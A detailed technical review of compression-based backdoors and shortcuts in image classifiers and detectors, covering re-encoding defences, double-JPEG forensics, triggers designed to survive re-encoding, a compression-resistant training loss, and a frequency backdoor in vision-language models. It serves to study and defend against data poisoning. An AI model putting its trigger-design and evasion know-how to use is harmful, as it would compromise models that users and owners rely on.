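Matching the content of real and generated images does not remove the bias either. Some developers pass each photograph through an image generator's autoencoder, which compresses it into a short code and reconstructs a nearly identical "generated" copy. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) found in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* that these copies contain more fine detail than the photographs, probably because JPEG had removed it and the autoencoder filled it in again. SAFE, a frequency-based detector, recognised 93% of the copies, but far fewer after the researchers deleted the highest frequencies.

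### Format bias in the test images

Some detectors calculate a score with an existing model instead of training on examples of generated images. They can't learn a shortcut from GenImage, but a format difference in the test images can still distort their results. Zhou and Wang audited such methods in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (June 2026), using 800 ImageNet photographs and 100 images from each of seven generators.

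One method, modelled on the detector AEROBLADE, passes an image through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and measures how much it changes, on the assumption that generated images change less. Zhou and Wang measured the change with two older image networks, AlexNet and VGG-16. Another method, modelled on RIGID, adds noise to an image and measures how much its representation in a vision model changes. As a control, Zhou and Wang also included a simple comparison with the most similar photographs.

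They ran every test on the original files and again after re-encoding all images at quality 95. In each case they also tested copies compressed further at quality 50. The results are AUROC values, which give the probability that a random generated image gets a more suspicious score than a random photograph, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Original files | Original files, then quality 50 | All at quality 95 | All at quality 95, then quality 50 |
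|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, AlexNet | 0.740 | 0.762 | 0.749 | 0.760 |
| Autoencoder, VGG-16 | 0.825 | 0.776 | 0.835 | 0.775 |
| Noise | 0.692 | 0.677 | 0.682 | 0.675 |
| Similar photographs | 0.568 | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.557 |

Re-encoding at quality 95 changed the basic scores by at most 0.01, but it had more effect on the apparent benefit of strong compression. On the original files, strong compression seemed to improve the AlexNet version's score by 0.022. Zhou and Wang attribute this to the file formats, since further compression initially harms existing JPEGs less than PNGs. Re-encoding halved the improvement.

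They attribute the remainder to BigGAN, whose AlexNet score rose from 0.879 to 0.979, and the arithmetic supports this. Each generator contributed 100 images, so the overall score is the average of the seven generators' scores, and BigGAN's rise of 0.1 adds 0.014 to it. The overall score rose by only 0.011, so the average for the other six generators must have fallen slightly.

Zhou and Wang suspect that BigGAN's low-resolution images react unusually to compression because this version of the method enlarges them. The images are 128×128 in GenImage, and the method resizes everything to 512. When Zhou and Wang left images at their original resolution, the AlexNet score fell steadily with compression, which fits their explanation. If they are right, the odd result is a size bias, which re-encoding can't remove because it equalises compression but not dimensions. With only 100 images per generator,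 however, small differences are uncertain.

Checking only file types would miss some biases. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested detectors on 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 generated faces, all 1024×1024 JPEGs. After a reviewer asked about compression, they examined 250 files from each class and found that all the photographs used one table of quantisation steps and all the generated faces used another, with much smaller steps. The tables alone could separate the classes. The best detector had reached an AUROC of 0.996 on these images, and the researchers say they can't tell how much of this came from compression.

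### Ordinary image classifiers

Compression can also become a shortcut in models that recognise objects. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 pretrained vision models in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. For some models trained on images and captions, a simple classifier could correctly identify more than 80% of the time which of six JPEG settings had been applied, based on the model's internal representations.

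A follow-up, *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), looked for the cause in the training data. The researchers measured the association between JPEG settings and class in ImageNet using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). V was only 0.047 for the usual version with 1,000 classes and 0.067 for a larger version with about 21,000. Models trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression, but the two versions also differ in other ways.

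Stojnić and colleagues therefore varied the association between class and compression themselves. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings, with qualities from 75 to 95, then compressed a chosen share of its images with that setting and the rest with randomly chosen settings. As the share grew, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images compressed by the same rule, because the models increasingly learned the compression setting instead of the object. The models also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of camera, although the researchers had manipulated only JPEG compression.

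Common changes to training images reduced the problem. The researchers measured accuracy once when images of the correct class shared the test image's JPEG setting and once when images of the wrong classes did. For a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet, the gap was 2.7 percentage points. Training with random colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey reduced the gap to 1.4 points, but ordinary accuracy fell from 78.2% to 77.3%.

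A difference in format does not always become a shortcut. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) trained models on real clips encoded with MPEG-4 Part 2 and generated clips encoded with H.264. Compared with training on H.264 alone, this made a noticeable difference to only one of the models. Both codecs are lossy, so the contrast may have been harder to learn than the one between JPEG and PNG.

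### How this differs from a planted trigger

An accidental shortcut and a planted compression trigger can rely on the same learned feature. GenImage resembles the version of Yang and colleagues' clean-label attack that compresses the whole target class. A normal test can miss both problems because a test set from the same source has the same format difference.

In the accidental case, though, nobody has chosen the target. JPEG marks point to "photograph" in GenImage only because of how people collected the files. No adversary is adapting either, so developers can correct the difference once they discover it. An attacker who expects that correction might switch codecs or add a second pattern to the trigger.

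Someone can still exploit the shortcut later. Saving a generated image as a JPEG may be enough to pass it off as a photograph. *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025) reports that most existing detectors fail quickly when generated images are slightly compressed, often classifying them as real.

### A simple audit

The owner of a dataset can look for such shortcuts before training a model. The audit begins with a table that lists, for each label, how many files have each format, quality factor, colour resolution and image size. Quality numbers differ between programs, so it is safer to record the quantisation tables themselves. Cramér's V summarises each comparison:

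V = √(χ² / (n · min(r − 1, c − 1)))

Here n is the number of images, r the number of labels and c the number of different settings. χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if label and setting were unrelated. For file format in GenImage, V is 1. The owner needs to compare a low V with the value expected by chance, which they can estimate by shuffling the labels and recalculating. For the usual ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and roughly 1.28 million training images, chance alone would give about 0.03.

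The next step is to train a small classifier, such as a decision tree, on these properties alone, without any pixels. This catches combinations that separate tables might miss. If the classifier predicts the labels of held-out files better than it does with shuffled labels, the dataset may contain a shortcut. The table below shows what the audit would find in three datasets for detecting generated images. The description of ForenSynths, an older dataset, comes from Grommelt and colleagues.

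| Dataset | File format | Quantisation tables | Image size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenImage | separates the classes | only photographs have them | differs |
| Faces used by Singh and colleagues | same | separate the classes | same |
| ForenSynths | same (PNG) | none | same |

ForenSynths would pass the audit of file properties, although most of its photographs were JPEGs before someone resized them and saved them as PNGs. File properties reflect only the last save, but marks from earlier JPEG compression may survive in the pixels. The audit therefore also needs records of where the images came from, or a test for those marks.

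The video experiment shows that a positive result doesn't prove a model uses the shortcut. To find out whether it does, the owner can train the model, re-save test images from each class in the other class's format, and measure how much the scores change.

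## Does re-encoding every image alike remove a compression trigger?

If one class of images has compression marks and the others don't, re-encoding every image with one codec and one setting works fairly well against this simple trigger, but only if the defender re-encodes the training images as well as the images the model later receives. Re-encoding only the incoming images can set off the backdoor on all of them. An attacker who expects this defence can use uneven compression within each image as the trigger, which mostly survives re-encoding.

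### Training images, incoming images, or both

Let T be the attacker's compression and R the defender's re-encoding. The poisoned training set contains clean images x with their correct labels y, and compressed images T(x) with the target label yₜ. Suppose the clean images initially have no compression marks, and R leaves marks similar to those of T. The table shows what should happen in each case.

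| Defender re-encodes | Model learns | Ordinary image in use | Attacker's compressed image in use | Measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | x → y, T(x) → yₜ | correct class | target class | yes |
| Only training images | R(x) → y, R(T(x)) → yₜ | correct class, perhaps less often | correct class, if R erases the marks of T | no |
| Only incoming images | x → y, T(x) → yₜ | target class | target class | yes |
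| Both | R(x) → y, R(T(x)) → yₜ | correct class | correct class, if R erases the marks of T | yes |

If the defender re-encodes nothing, the attack works as Yang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues reported.

Re-encoding only the incoming images is worse than doing nothing, because it adds the trigger to every image. Duan and colleagues tested this defence on poisoned images, but the success rates of both attacks also show its effect on clean ones. Yang and colleagues measured their success rate by compressing clean test images and counting how many the model assigned to the target class. A defender who re-encodes at the same quality does the same thing, so their 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 means that this defence would send 100% of harmless images to the target class. Accuracy would fall to about 10%, because only images that really belong to that class would be classified correctly.

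Choosing a particular quality setting for re-encoding offers little protection, because the backdoor of Duan and colleagues responded to clean images compressed at any quality from 10 to 90. Their version with fixed quantisation tables responded less at other settings, so a defender might happen to choose a setting that triggers it less. If the backdoor also needs a secret pattern, re-encoding does not trigger it on ordinary images, but it supplies the required compression on every image, so the attacker only has to add the pattern.

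When the defender re-encodes only the training images, all of them have compression marks, so the marks alone no longer predict the label. If R(T(x)) looks the same as R(x), the poisoned images are just mislabelled images, and nothing in the training data links compression to the target class. The wrong labels may still reduce the model's accuracy somewhat. The model may also perform slightly worse in use because it was trained on compressed images but receives lossless ones. If R(T(x)) still differs from R(x), the model can learn that difference as a backdoor trigger. An attacker who knows the defender's settings could then activate the backdoor by compressing an image twice, first with T and then with R.

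Re-encoding both sets avoids the mismatch between training and use, but its success also depends on whether R(T(x)) and R(x) can be told apart. If a backdoor forms around images that have been compressed twice, an innocent user's photograph that a phone saved as a JPEG may activate the backdoor after the defender re-encodes the image.

### Why a second compression may not erase the first

Investigators of forged photographs have studied the same problem for about twenty years. A person who edits a JPEG and saves it again compresses it twice, and the coefficients may show this. Mahdian and Saic, in *Detecting Double Compressed JPEG Images*, give the formula for the stored integer. Multiplying it by the new step gives the decoded coefficient:

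c″ = q₂ · round( round(c / q₁) · q₁ / q₂ )

Here c is the original DCT coefficient, q₁ is the quantisation step of the first compression and q₂ that of the second.

Take a step of 12 followed by a step of 5. After the first compression, the coefficient can only be a multiple of 12.

| After step 12 | 0 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 5 | 0 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 12 |
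| Stored integer | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| After step 5 | 0 | 10 | 25 | 35 | 50 | 60 |

In an image compressed only with step 5, this coefficient could be any multiple of 5, but in the twice-compressed image it is never 5, 15, 20, 30, 40, 45 or 55. These gaps repeat every 60 and are visible in a histogram of the coefficient over many blocks, so the first compression can still be detected even though the second changed most of the values.

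Rounding a coefficient with step 4 and then step 12 gives exactly the same result as rounding it with step 12 alone. Direct rounding with step 12 switches from one multiple of 12 to the next at 6, 18, 30 and so on. Those numbers lie halfway between neighbouring multiples of 4, so the earlier rounding never moves a coefficient across them. For example, 5 becomes 4 and then 0, while 7 becomes 8 and then 12, the same results as rounding directly with step 12. This holds whenever the second step is an odd multiple of the first, including when the two steps are equal.

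If the second step is an even multiple of the first, rounding twice can give a different result from rounding once. With a step of 6 followed by 12, a coefficient of 4 first becomes 6, which is halfway between 0 and 12. An encoder that rounds halves away from zero then makes it 12, whereas rounding 4 directly to a multiple of 12 gives 0. As a result, only coefficients between −3 and 3 become 0, instead of those between −6 and 6. Mahdian and Saic say that the usual artefacts do not appear when the second step is any whole multiple of the first. They are right about the gaps, but an even multiple can still change how often each value occurs.

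To erase the first compression exactly, a defender would have to make all 64 steps in both the brightness and colour tables odd multiples of the original steps. The usual quality settings do not do this. For example, going from quality 75 to quality 20 raises the first three brightness steps from 8, 6 and 5 to 40, 28 and 25. The first and third become five times as large, but 28 is not a multiple of 6.

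### How often the traces remain visible

Re-encoding may not need to erase the traces of earlier compression completely, as long as those that remain are too weak to learn. Mahdian and Saic tested how often they could detect a second compression from the histograms of low-frequency brightness coefficients. They trained a classifier for each quantisation step and tested it on 1,000 images, with the false-alarm rate set to 1%. The table gives the share of twice-compressed images that they detected.

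| Second quality | First quality 75 | First quality 80 | First quality 90 | First quality 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 86% | 14% | 1% |
| 60 | 93% | 69% | 69% | 27% |
| 70 | 98% | 95% | 44% | 1% |
| 80 | 100% | – | 93% | 1% |
| 90 | 100% | 100% | – | 99% |
| 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |

When the second compression was milder than the first, the method almost always found the traces. *Deep Multi-scale Discriminative Networks for Double JPEG Compression Forensics* (2019) likewise reports that a stronger second compression easily conceals them. But strength is not the only factor. When the second compression was at quality 50, an earlier one at quality 80 was much easier to detect than a stronger one at 75. The ratios between the quantisation steps explain this well, because traces are harder to detect when the new step is close to a whole multiple of the old one. Going from 75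 to 50 roughly doubles the steps, so many are close to a whole multiple. Going from 80 to 50 raises the first brightness step from 6 to 16, which is not.

For the default trigger of Yang and colleagues, which uses quality 75, re-encoding at 80 or above would therefore leave a trace that this method detects every time. Re-encoding at 50 would hide the trace much better but lose more detail. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's setting can't choose the ratio of quantisation steps, and can only compress strongly and hope that the resulting ratio hides the trace.

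These figures do not directly predict attack success. The forensic method needs enough blocks to build a histogram, and a 32×32 image has only 16 brightness blocks, so gaps in a single coefficient's histogram would be hard to see. But a neural network can combine all the coefficients and learn from thousands of images. It may also use traces that the forensic method ignores.

Duan and colleagues provide some evidence that a network can distinguish the two histories. They re-encoded clean and poisoned traffic signs at qualities from 90 to 10. When the upper limit on the steps during training rose from 15 to 75, the average share of clean images assigned to the target class fell from 99.7% to 82.0%, while the share of poisoned images stayed at about 99.7% or higher. With the higher limit, the models therefore still treated clean and poisoned images differently after re-encoding, probably because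 the larger steps had left stronger marks. These models had not trained on re-encoded images, so the experiment does not show how large the difference would be if the defender re-encoded both sets.

### Grids, pixels and other codecs

The worked examples assume that both compressions divide the image into the same 8×8 blocks. Cropping three columns from the left between the two compressions makes each new block contain parts of two old ones, so the formula no longer applies. *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (2021) notes that a pasted region has a 63 in 64 chance of being misaligned, because only one of the 64 possible offsets matches the grid. A random crop would have the same chance. Misalignment removes the neat gaps in the histogram, but the old block edges may remain faintly visible inside the new blocks.

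The examples and the derivation in *Block-level Double JPEG Compression Detection for Image Forgery Localization* (2020) also leave out the rounding and clipping of pixels between the two compressions. A decoder rounds each pixel to a whole number and clips values below 0 or above 255, so when the encoder transforms the pixels again, the coefficients are only close to multiples of the old steps. In a greyscale image without clipping, pixel rounding typically changes a coefficient by about 0.3. This would push about one coefficient in twelve to a different value if the step is 1, but hardly any if the step is 2 or more. Pixel rounding therefore matters most at very high quality, or where a coefficient lies exactly halfway between two values.

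Applying the same compression again can therefore change an image. Si and Lyu (2025) prove in *Tamper-evident Image using JPEG Fixed Points* that repeating it eventually produces an image that no longer changes, which they call a fixed point. Their proof covers greyscale blocks, and in tests on a million random blocks the changes stopped after a few rounds.

If the defender's re-encoding R is the same compression as the attacker's T, the clean image x goes through the sequence x, T(x), T(T(x)) and so on, and the poisoned image T(x) goes through the same sequence one round ahead. If the defender keeps compressing both until neither changes, they become identical, so no trace is left for a model to learn. This requires the attacker's exact codec and quantisation tables, and images that nobody has cropped or resized in between. Otherwise, the two images may end at different fixed points.

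Learned codecs have no table of DCT steps, so the rule about odd multiples doesn't apply to them. They still round numbers inside the network, and repeated compression behaves partly as it does with JPEG. In *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images*, Bergmann, Brand and Riess (2025) studied JPEG AI, a learned codec that became an international standard in February 2025. Each round of compression changed the image less than the one before, which let them recognise images the codec had already compressed. They also cite earlier work in which a stronger second compression erased the traces of the first.

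### The test with shared compression

Li, Chen and Chen measured what happens when all images go through the same lossy codec. They were studying ordinary storage and transmission of a dataset, but the effect on the model is the same as re-encoding both sets. They used Mbt-2018, a learned codec, for most of their main comparisons. They tested the two compression triggers and three other invisible ones: FTrojan, which changes frequencies; WaNet, which bends the image; and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours.

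They also tried to restore each attack with a method they call Universal Attack Reactivation. It makes the encoder use more data for the parts of a poisoned image that contain its high-frequency detail, so that more of the trigger survives. The table shows attack success rates with ordinary shared compression and with this method.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, reactivated | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, reactivated |
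|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 23.2% | 95.1% | 30.8% | 94.0% |
| Duan and colleagues (modified) | 27.1% | 98.2% | 28.6% | 97.5% |
| FTrojan | 12.5% | 94.9% | 31.2% | 92.3% |
| BppAttack | 44.2% | 96.2% | 32.7% | 96.0% |
| WaNet | 77.6% | 98.4% | 79.0% | 98.9% |

Shared compression severely weakened the two compression triggers. The remaining success rates are inflated, because they seem to include test images that already belong to the target class. FTrojan's rate fell as low as 10.7% on CIFAR-10 with another network, close to the 10% that an ineffective backdoor would score if those images were counted. When they are excluded, the trigger from Yang and colleagues still sent about 15% of the other images to the target class, and the one from Duan and colleagues sent about 19%. On CelebA, where class 0 contains about 28% of the images, hardly any effect remains if that class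 was the target.

So R did not hide T completely on CIFAR-10. The experiment does not show why, but surviving traces of the first compression are a likely explanation. The models were 92.3% and 92.1% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 93.6% for a model trained without poisoned data. Mislabelled images may account for part of the drop in accuracy.

The results for reactivated attacks are less reassuring, but here the attacker controls how the dataset is encoded. A defender who decodes the files and re-encodes them all alike would remove that control. The method may also create a trigger of its own. To prevent this, the researchers encoded clean images with settings borrowed from randomly chosen poisoned images. Yet when they removed the original triggers and kept the special encoding, 41% to 48% of traffic signs were still classified as the target class. The rate fell below 1%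 when they removed the special encoding too. They conclude that the method mainly preserves the original trigger, but the encoding evidently contributed substantially.

Two clean-label attacks, Sleeper Agent and Narcissus, succeeded only 10% and 17% of the time on traffic signs after shared compression. Reactivation raised these rates to 45% and 50%. The researchers also redesigned the Narcissus trigger by running a learned codec, Cheng-2020, inside the optimisation. This raised success with that codec from 23.5% to 67.5%, but the same trigger reached only 11.1% with another learned codec, ELIC. A defender using a codec the attacker did not expect would have stopped this particular trigger.

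### Why Duan and colleagues reported resistance to JPEG

Duan and colleagues say that their backdoor resists JPEG compression, and their measurements support this. They compressed poisoned test images at many qualities, and the model still assigned almost all of them to the target class. But they left the training images unchanged, so they tested only the re-encoding of incoming images. The model had learned to treat JPEG artefacts as the trigger, so compressing the images again was unlikely to remove it. Doing so would also send clean images to the target class, making the defence's failure easy to notice.

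Li, Chen and Chen compressed the clean training images too, so compression marks no longer distinguished clean images from poisoned ones. They also replaced the optimised quantisation tables with a fixed JPEG compression, because they assumed the attacker supplies data but does not run the training. They say their low success rates do not describe the original attack.

Someone who trains a model on other people's data has the option of re-encoding both the training images and the inputs. In the scenario of Duan and colleagues, however, the customer never handles the training images and can only re-encode the inputs, and doing so activates the backdoor.

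### A trigger made of uneven quality

Even if all images are compressed, an attacker can vary how the loss is distributed within each one. Some codecs support region-of-interest coding, in which the encoder keeps more detail in chosen parts of a picture. A hospital might use it to preserve a suspicious spot on a scan while saving space elsewhere. The decoder needs no modification because the detail is allocated entirely during encoding.

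Li, Chen and Chen's Compression-Adapted Attack encodes each poisoned image with a checkerboard mask, keeping more fine detail in the light squares than in the dark ones. Clean images are compressed evenly throughout. Because both kinds are compressed, a model can't separate them by the presence of compression marks, but it can learn to associate the alternating pattern of sharper and slightly smoother squares with the target class.

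Compressing the whole image evenly afterwards can't easily undo this pattern. It may remove detail from the light squares, but it cannot restore what the first encoder discarded from the dark ones. The difference disappears only when the new compression is strong enough to make the light squares about as smooth as the dark ones, and compression that strong also removes detail the model needs.

The researchers resized images to 64×64 pixels and used a coarse pattern of 2×2 squares and a finer one of 8×8. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the attack reached practically 100% success on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA using Mbt-2018. Using JPEG, its success rates on the same datasets were 97.2%, 99.8% and 99.9% with a ResNet-18. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. Reducing the poisoning to 2% on CIFAR-10 still gave 98.9% success.

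The attacker does not need to encode the clean images. On traffic signs, the attack's success rate stayed at 100% when the researchers replaced half or all of the attacker's clean images with uncompressed ones. A pattern inside the poisoned images would explain this, although compression marks could also have helped when none of the clean images were compressed.

They then re-encoded traffic signs with ordinary JPEG. The table gives the attack success rates, with the reactivated FTrojan for comparison.

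| Trigger | No re-encoding | Quality 90 | Quality 75 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, 2×2 | 100% | 97.1% | 95.7% | 79.6% |
| Checkerboard, 8×8 | 100% | 96.6% | 88.9% | 73.3% |
| Concentric squares | 100% | 98.1% | 96.4% | not reported |
| Random choice of the three | 100% | 95.3% | 85.3% | not reported |
| Reactivated FTrojan | 89.3% | 25.6% | 17.9% | 10.8% |

Re-encoding at quality 90 barely affected the uneven-quality triggers. Re-encoding at quality 50 weakened them but also reduced accuracy on clean images by 6 to 9 percentage points across the attacks tested. With the finer checkerboard, it reduced accuracy from 99.1% to 90.0%, and nearly three quarters of the attacks still succeeded.

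Li, Chen and Chen do not say whether they also re-encoded the training images in this test. The large loss of accuracy suggests that they did not, since a model trained on images of the same quality would probably have lost less. If so, the results do not show how well the trigger would work if both sets were re-encoded, which is the stronger defence. Training on the weakened pattern might stop the backdoor from forming, or it might teach the model to respond to a fainter version.

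A related experiment, in which researchers blurred all the traffic-sign training images, suggests that changing the training images alone would not be enough. With a mild 3×3-pixel blur, the attack success rate was 100% for the coarse pattern and 93.9% for the fine one. A stronger 7×7-pixel blur reduced these rates to 96.2% and 80.7%. The researchers did not report the effect on clean accuracy. Like JPEG, blurring smooths the light and dark squares alike, but it differs in other ways, so this is only indirect evidence about re-encoding.

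### Finding the uneven pattern

In an inspection test, people could not reliably see the pattern. They were wrong about 52.4% of the images, roughly the same as guessing. A simple linear detector did better. Li, Chen and Chen trained it on the strengths of the frequencies in each image and tested it on new images. They measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rates for poisoned and clean images. Guessing would score 50%.

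| Detector trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, 2×2 | Checkerboard, 2×2 | 86.9% |
| Checkerboard, 8×8 | Checkerboard, 8×8 | 71.0% |
| Checkerboard, 8×8 | Checkerboard, 2×2 | 60.5% |
| Checkerboard, 8×8 | Reactivated FTrojan | 52.5% |

The attacker therefore faces a trade-off, because the coarse pattern survives re-encoding better than the fine one but is also easier to detect. However, the defender's detector works well only when it has been given the right pattern in advance.

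Even the best of these results is too weak for removing individual images. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 images are poisoned and the detector correctly classifies 86.9% of the poisoned images and 86.9% of the clean ones. It would flag about 43 poisoned images and 124 clean ones. Deleting them all would leave about seven poisoned images among 833, or 0.8%. Li, Chen and Chen did not test poisoning rates below 2%, so it is unclear whether this would stop the attack.

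Comparing average detector scores across classes could be more effective than judging single images. If an attacker relabels 5% of the GTSRB training images as one traffic sign, that class gains nearly 2,000 images, while the average class has about 900. A detector that is only slightly better than guessing on single images could still give this class a noticeably higher average score than the others. The defender would first need to check how much the averages normally vary, because some signs contain more fine detail. An attacker could make the comparison harder by poisoning fewer images or spreading them over several target classes.

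## Does re-encoding remove other hidden triggers?

Re-encoding removes many faint, fine-grained triggers, but visible patches often survive it, and an attacker who expects it can use a coarser pattern. It became popular as a defence because it takes little compute and targets the high frequencies, where many invisible triggers lie. A defender can also put it in front of any model without access to the model's parameters or any clean data.

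### Early evidence, and training against compression

In 2022, *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* tested three ordinary triggers: Gaussian noise, a logo with the word "TEST", and a TrojanNN pattern designed to activate particular neurons. The tests used CIFAR-10 and a set of 224×224 photographs of 100 people's faces. Before compression, each trigger worked on more than 99% of images. The table gives the success rates after JPEG compression at quality 50, for ordinary backdoors and for backdoors trained to resist compression.

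| Trigger | Images | Ordinary backdoor | Compression-resistant backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 98.8% |
| Logo | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 99.4% |
| TrojanNN | CIFAR-10 | 54.7% | 99.7% |
| Noise | Faces | 11.5% | 81.8% |
| Logo | Faces | 96.1% | 99.5% |
| TrojanNN | Faces | 96.6% | 99.7% |

The paper's abstract reports that after compression, common backdoors succeed less than 10% of the time and compression-resistant ones more than 97%. Both figures are right for the noise trigger on CIFAR-10, but not for every result in the table. JPEG compression nearly eliminated the noise trigger, but the logo trigger still mostly worked. A logo's solid shapes have a lot of low-frequency content, which JPEG preserves because people would notice its loss.

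To build the resistant version, the attacker must control the training. For each triggered image x_b, the attacker makes a compressed copy x_bc, and trains the model to minimise

L = L₀(x_b) + L₀(x_bc) + α · L_FC

L_FC = λ₁ · ‖E_m(x_b) − E_m(x_bc)‖ + λ₂ · ‖E_m₋₁(x_b) − E_m₋₁(x_bc)‖

L₀ is the usual classification loss, with the target class as the label. E_m and E_m₋₁ are the outputs of the network's last and second-to-last layers. L_FC is small when the network represents the two versions of an image in nearly the same way. The researchers chose late layers because early ones react strongly to the fine detail that compression changes. They set α to 0.1, and for CIFAR-10 they used only the last layer.

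They made the compressed copies with JPEG, JPEG 2000 and WebP, but the resistance partly carried over to codecs not used in training. A CIFAR-10 model trained only on JPEG copies still assigned 68% of triggered images compressed with JPEG 2000 to the target class, and 72% of those compressed with WebP.

The experiments vary the trigger, the compression quality and the number of poisoned images, but not α, so they don't show how much L_FC contributes. Adding compressed copies to the training data without L_FC might have worked as well.

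A bigger problem with the interpretation is that the resistant model may assign any compressed image to the target class, with or without the noise or logo. The CIFAR-10 training set contained 3,000 compressed images, all labelled "dog", while the clean images were uncompressed. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, 500 relabelled JPEGs were enough to make compression itself a trigger. Classifying clean images after compression would have settled this, but the paper on the resistant model does not include that test.

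### A fine pattern and a coarser one

A newer attack, *Checkerboard*, allows a more direct test of the role of frequency. Its trigger makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker, in a chessboard pattern. (The checkerboard of Li, Chen and Chen varied compression quality instead of brightness.) On CIFAR-10, each pixel changes by 10 of the 255 brightness levels. The attacker adds the pattern to 20 of the 50,000 training images, all from the target class and correctly labelled. The trigger then works on 95.7% of test images from other classes.

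The attacker can derive this pattern without any data. The aim is to find a pattern g, with values between −1 and 1, that stands out as much as possible from the natural variation among photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so the researchers score a pattern by how much its neighbours differ:

a(g) = λ · Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β · Σ gᵢ²

The first sum runs over all pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours, the second over all pixels, and λ and β are positive constants. The score is highest for a checkerboard, where every pixel is +1 or −1 and has the opposite sign from its neighbours. By this reasoning, the most conspicuous trigger for a model is the finest possible pattern, because photographs contain so little fine alternation. JPEG also rounds this kind of pattern most coarsely.

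An attacker who expects JPEG can switch to squares of 2×2 pixels. The researchers tested this version with more poisoned images, using 100 instead of 20 on CIFAR-10 and 650 instead of 520 on ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes of larger photographs. The ImageNet-100 test used a change of 16 levels per pixel. The table shows attack success rates. "Strong" means the attacker doubled the trigger's strength at test time for CIFAR-10, or raised it by half for ImageNet-100.

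| Test set | JPEG quality | Fine, normal | Fine, strong | Coarse, normal | Coarse, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 3.1% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 47.5% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95 | 44.8% | 89.2% | 52.8% | 98.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | 50 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 20.7% | 67.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | 75 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 31.6% | 82.5% |
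| ImageNet-100 | 85 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 40.8% | 85.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | 95 | 53.7% | 76.0% | 50.1% | 88.0% |

JPEG compression at qualities from 50 to 85 stopped the fine pattern on both datasets, even when the attacker made it stronger. The coarse pattern survived much more often, though its success rates were very high only at the extra strength. On CIFAR-10, the coarse version also had five times as many poisoned images, so those results do not isolate the effect of frequency. The ImageNet-100 results are better evidence because the coarse version had only a quarter more poisoned images, yet its success rate at normal strength was between 21% and 41%, compared with almost zero for the fine pattern.

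With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and no defence, the coarser pattern succeeded only 33.9% of the time, compared with 95.7% for the fine one. Re-encoding therefore still has some value against an attacker who knows about it, because that attacker must poison more images or use a stronger trigger.

Rounding alone doesn't explain why the fine pattern failed so completely. In an evenly coloured area, the DCT formula gives a coefficient of about 66 for the finest wave pattern in each block and no more than 23 for any other. At quality 85, the standard steps for the finest patterns are around 30, so 66 becomes 60 and much of the checkerboard should remain. At quality 50, the step for the finest pattern is 99, so 66 is rounded up to 99 instead of down to zero. The remaining pattern is strong in the middle of each block and faint at the edges, and perhaps the model had learned to respond only to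 an even texture. It is also unclear from the paper whether the researchers compressed the training images, which would have changed what the model learned from the 20 poisoned ones.

The coarse pattern is also harder to remove with other filters. Strong blurring reduced the fine pattern's success on CIFAR-10 to about 1% or less, but left the coarse one at 51% to 71%. In another test, the researchers applied a DCT and deleted only the 4×4 corner of highest-frequency coefficients. That reduced the fine pattern's success to 1.2% with no loss of clean accuracy, so it defends against this trigger with less harm to accuracy than JPEG. Deleting a 16×16 corner still left the coarse pattern with a 25% success rate, or 88% at double strength.

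A trigger can bend the image instead of adding a pattern of light and dark. WaNet's trigger works this way, and it mostly survived the shared compression that Li, Chen and Chen tested.

### Triggers in models that write about images

The same question arises for vision-language models, which take an image and a written instruction and reply in text. *FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) puts a backdoor in three of them: BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. A backdoored model describes a triggered image more or less correctly but inserts text chosen by the attacker.

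To make the trigger, the attacker uses a Fourier transform to split an image into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phases carry most of the image's structure, so the attacker leaves them alone and mixes in some of the amplitudes of another picture:

Ã = (1 − M) · A_c + M · [(1 − α) · A_c + α · A_s]

A_c and A_s are the amplitudes of the clean image and the other picture. M is 1 for the frequencies the attacker wants to change and 0 elsewhere, and α, normally 0.15, sets the strength. The attacker, who needs access to the model, then fine-tunes only the projector, a fairly small component that passes information from the image part of the model to the language part. Of the image-text pairs used for fine-tuning, 40% were poisoned.

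The researchers tested JPEG on captions for two sets of photographs, Flickr8k and COCO. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Flickr8k, no defence | Flickr8k, JPEG | COCO, no defence | COCO, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 99.6% | 64.0% | 89.3% | 55.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.8% | 64.0% | 83.6% | 59.1% |
| LLaVA | 98.4% | 53.2% | 54.5% | 51.6% |

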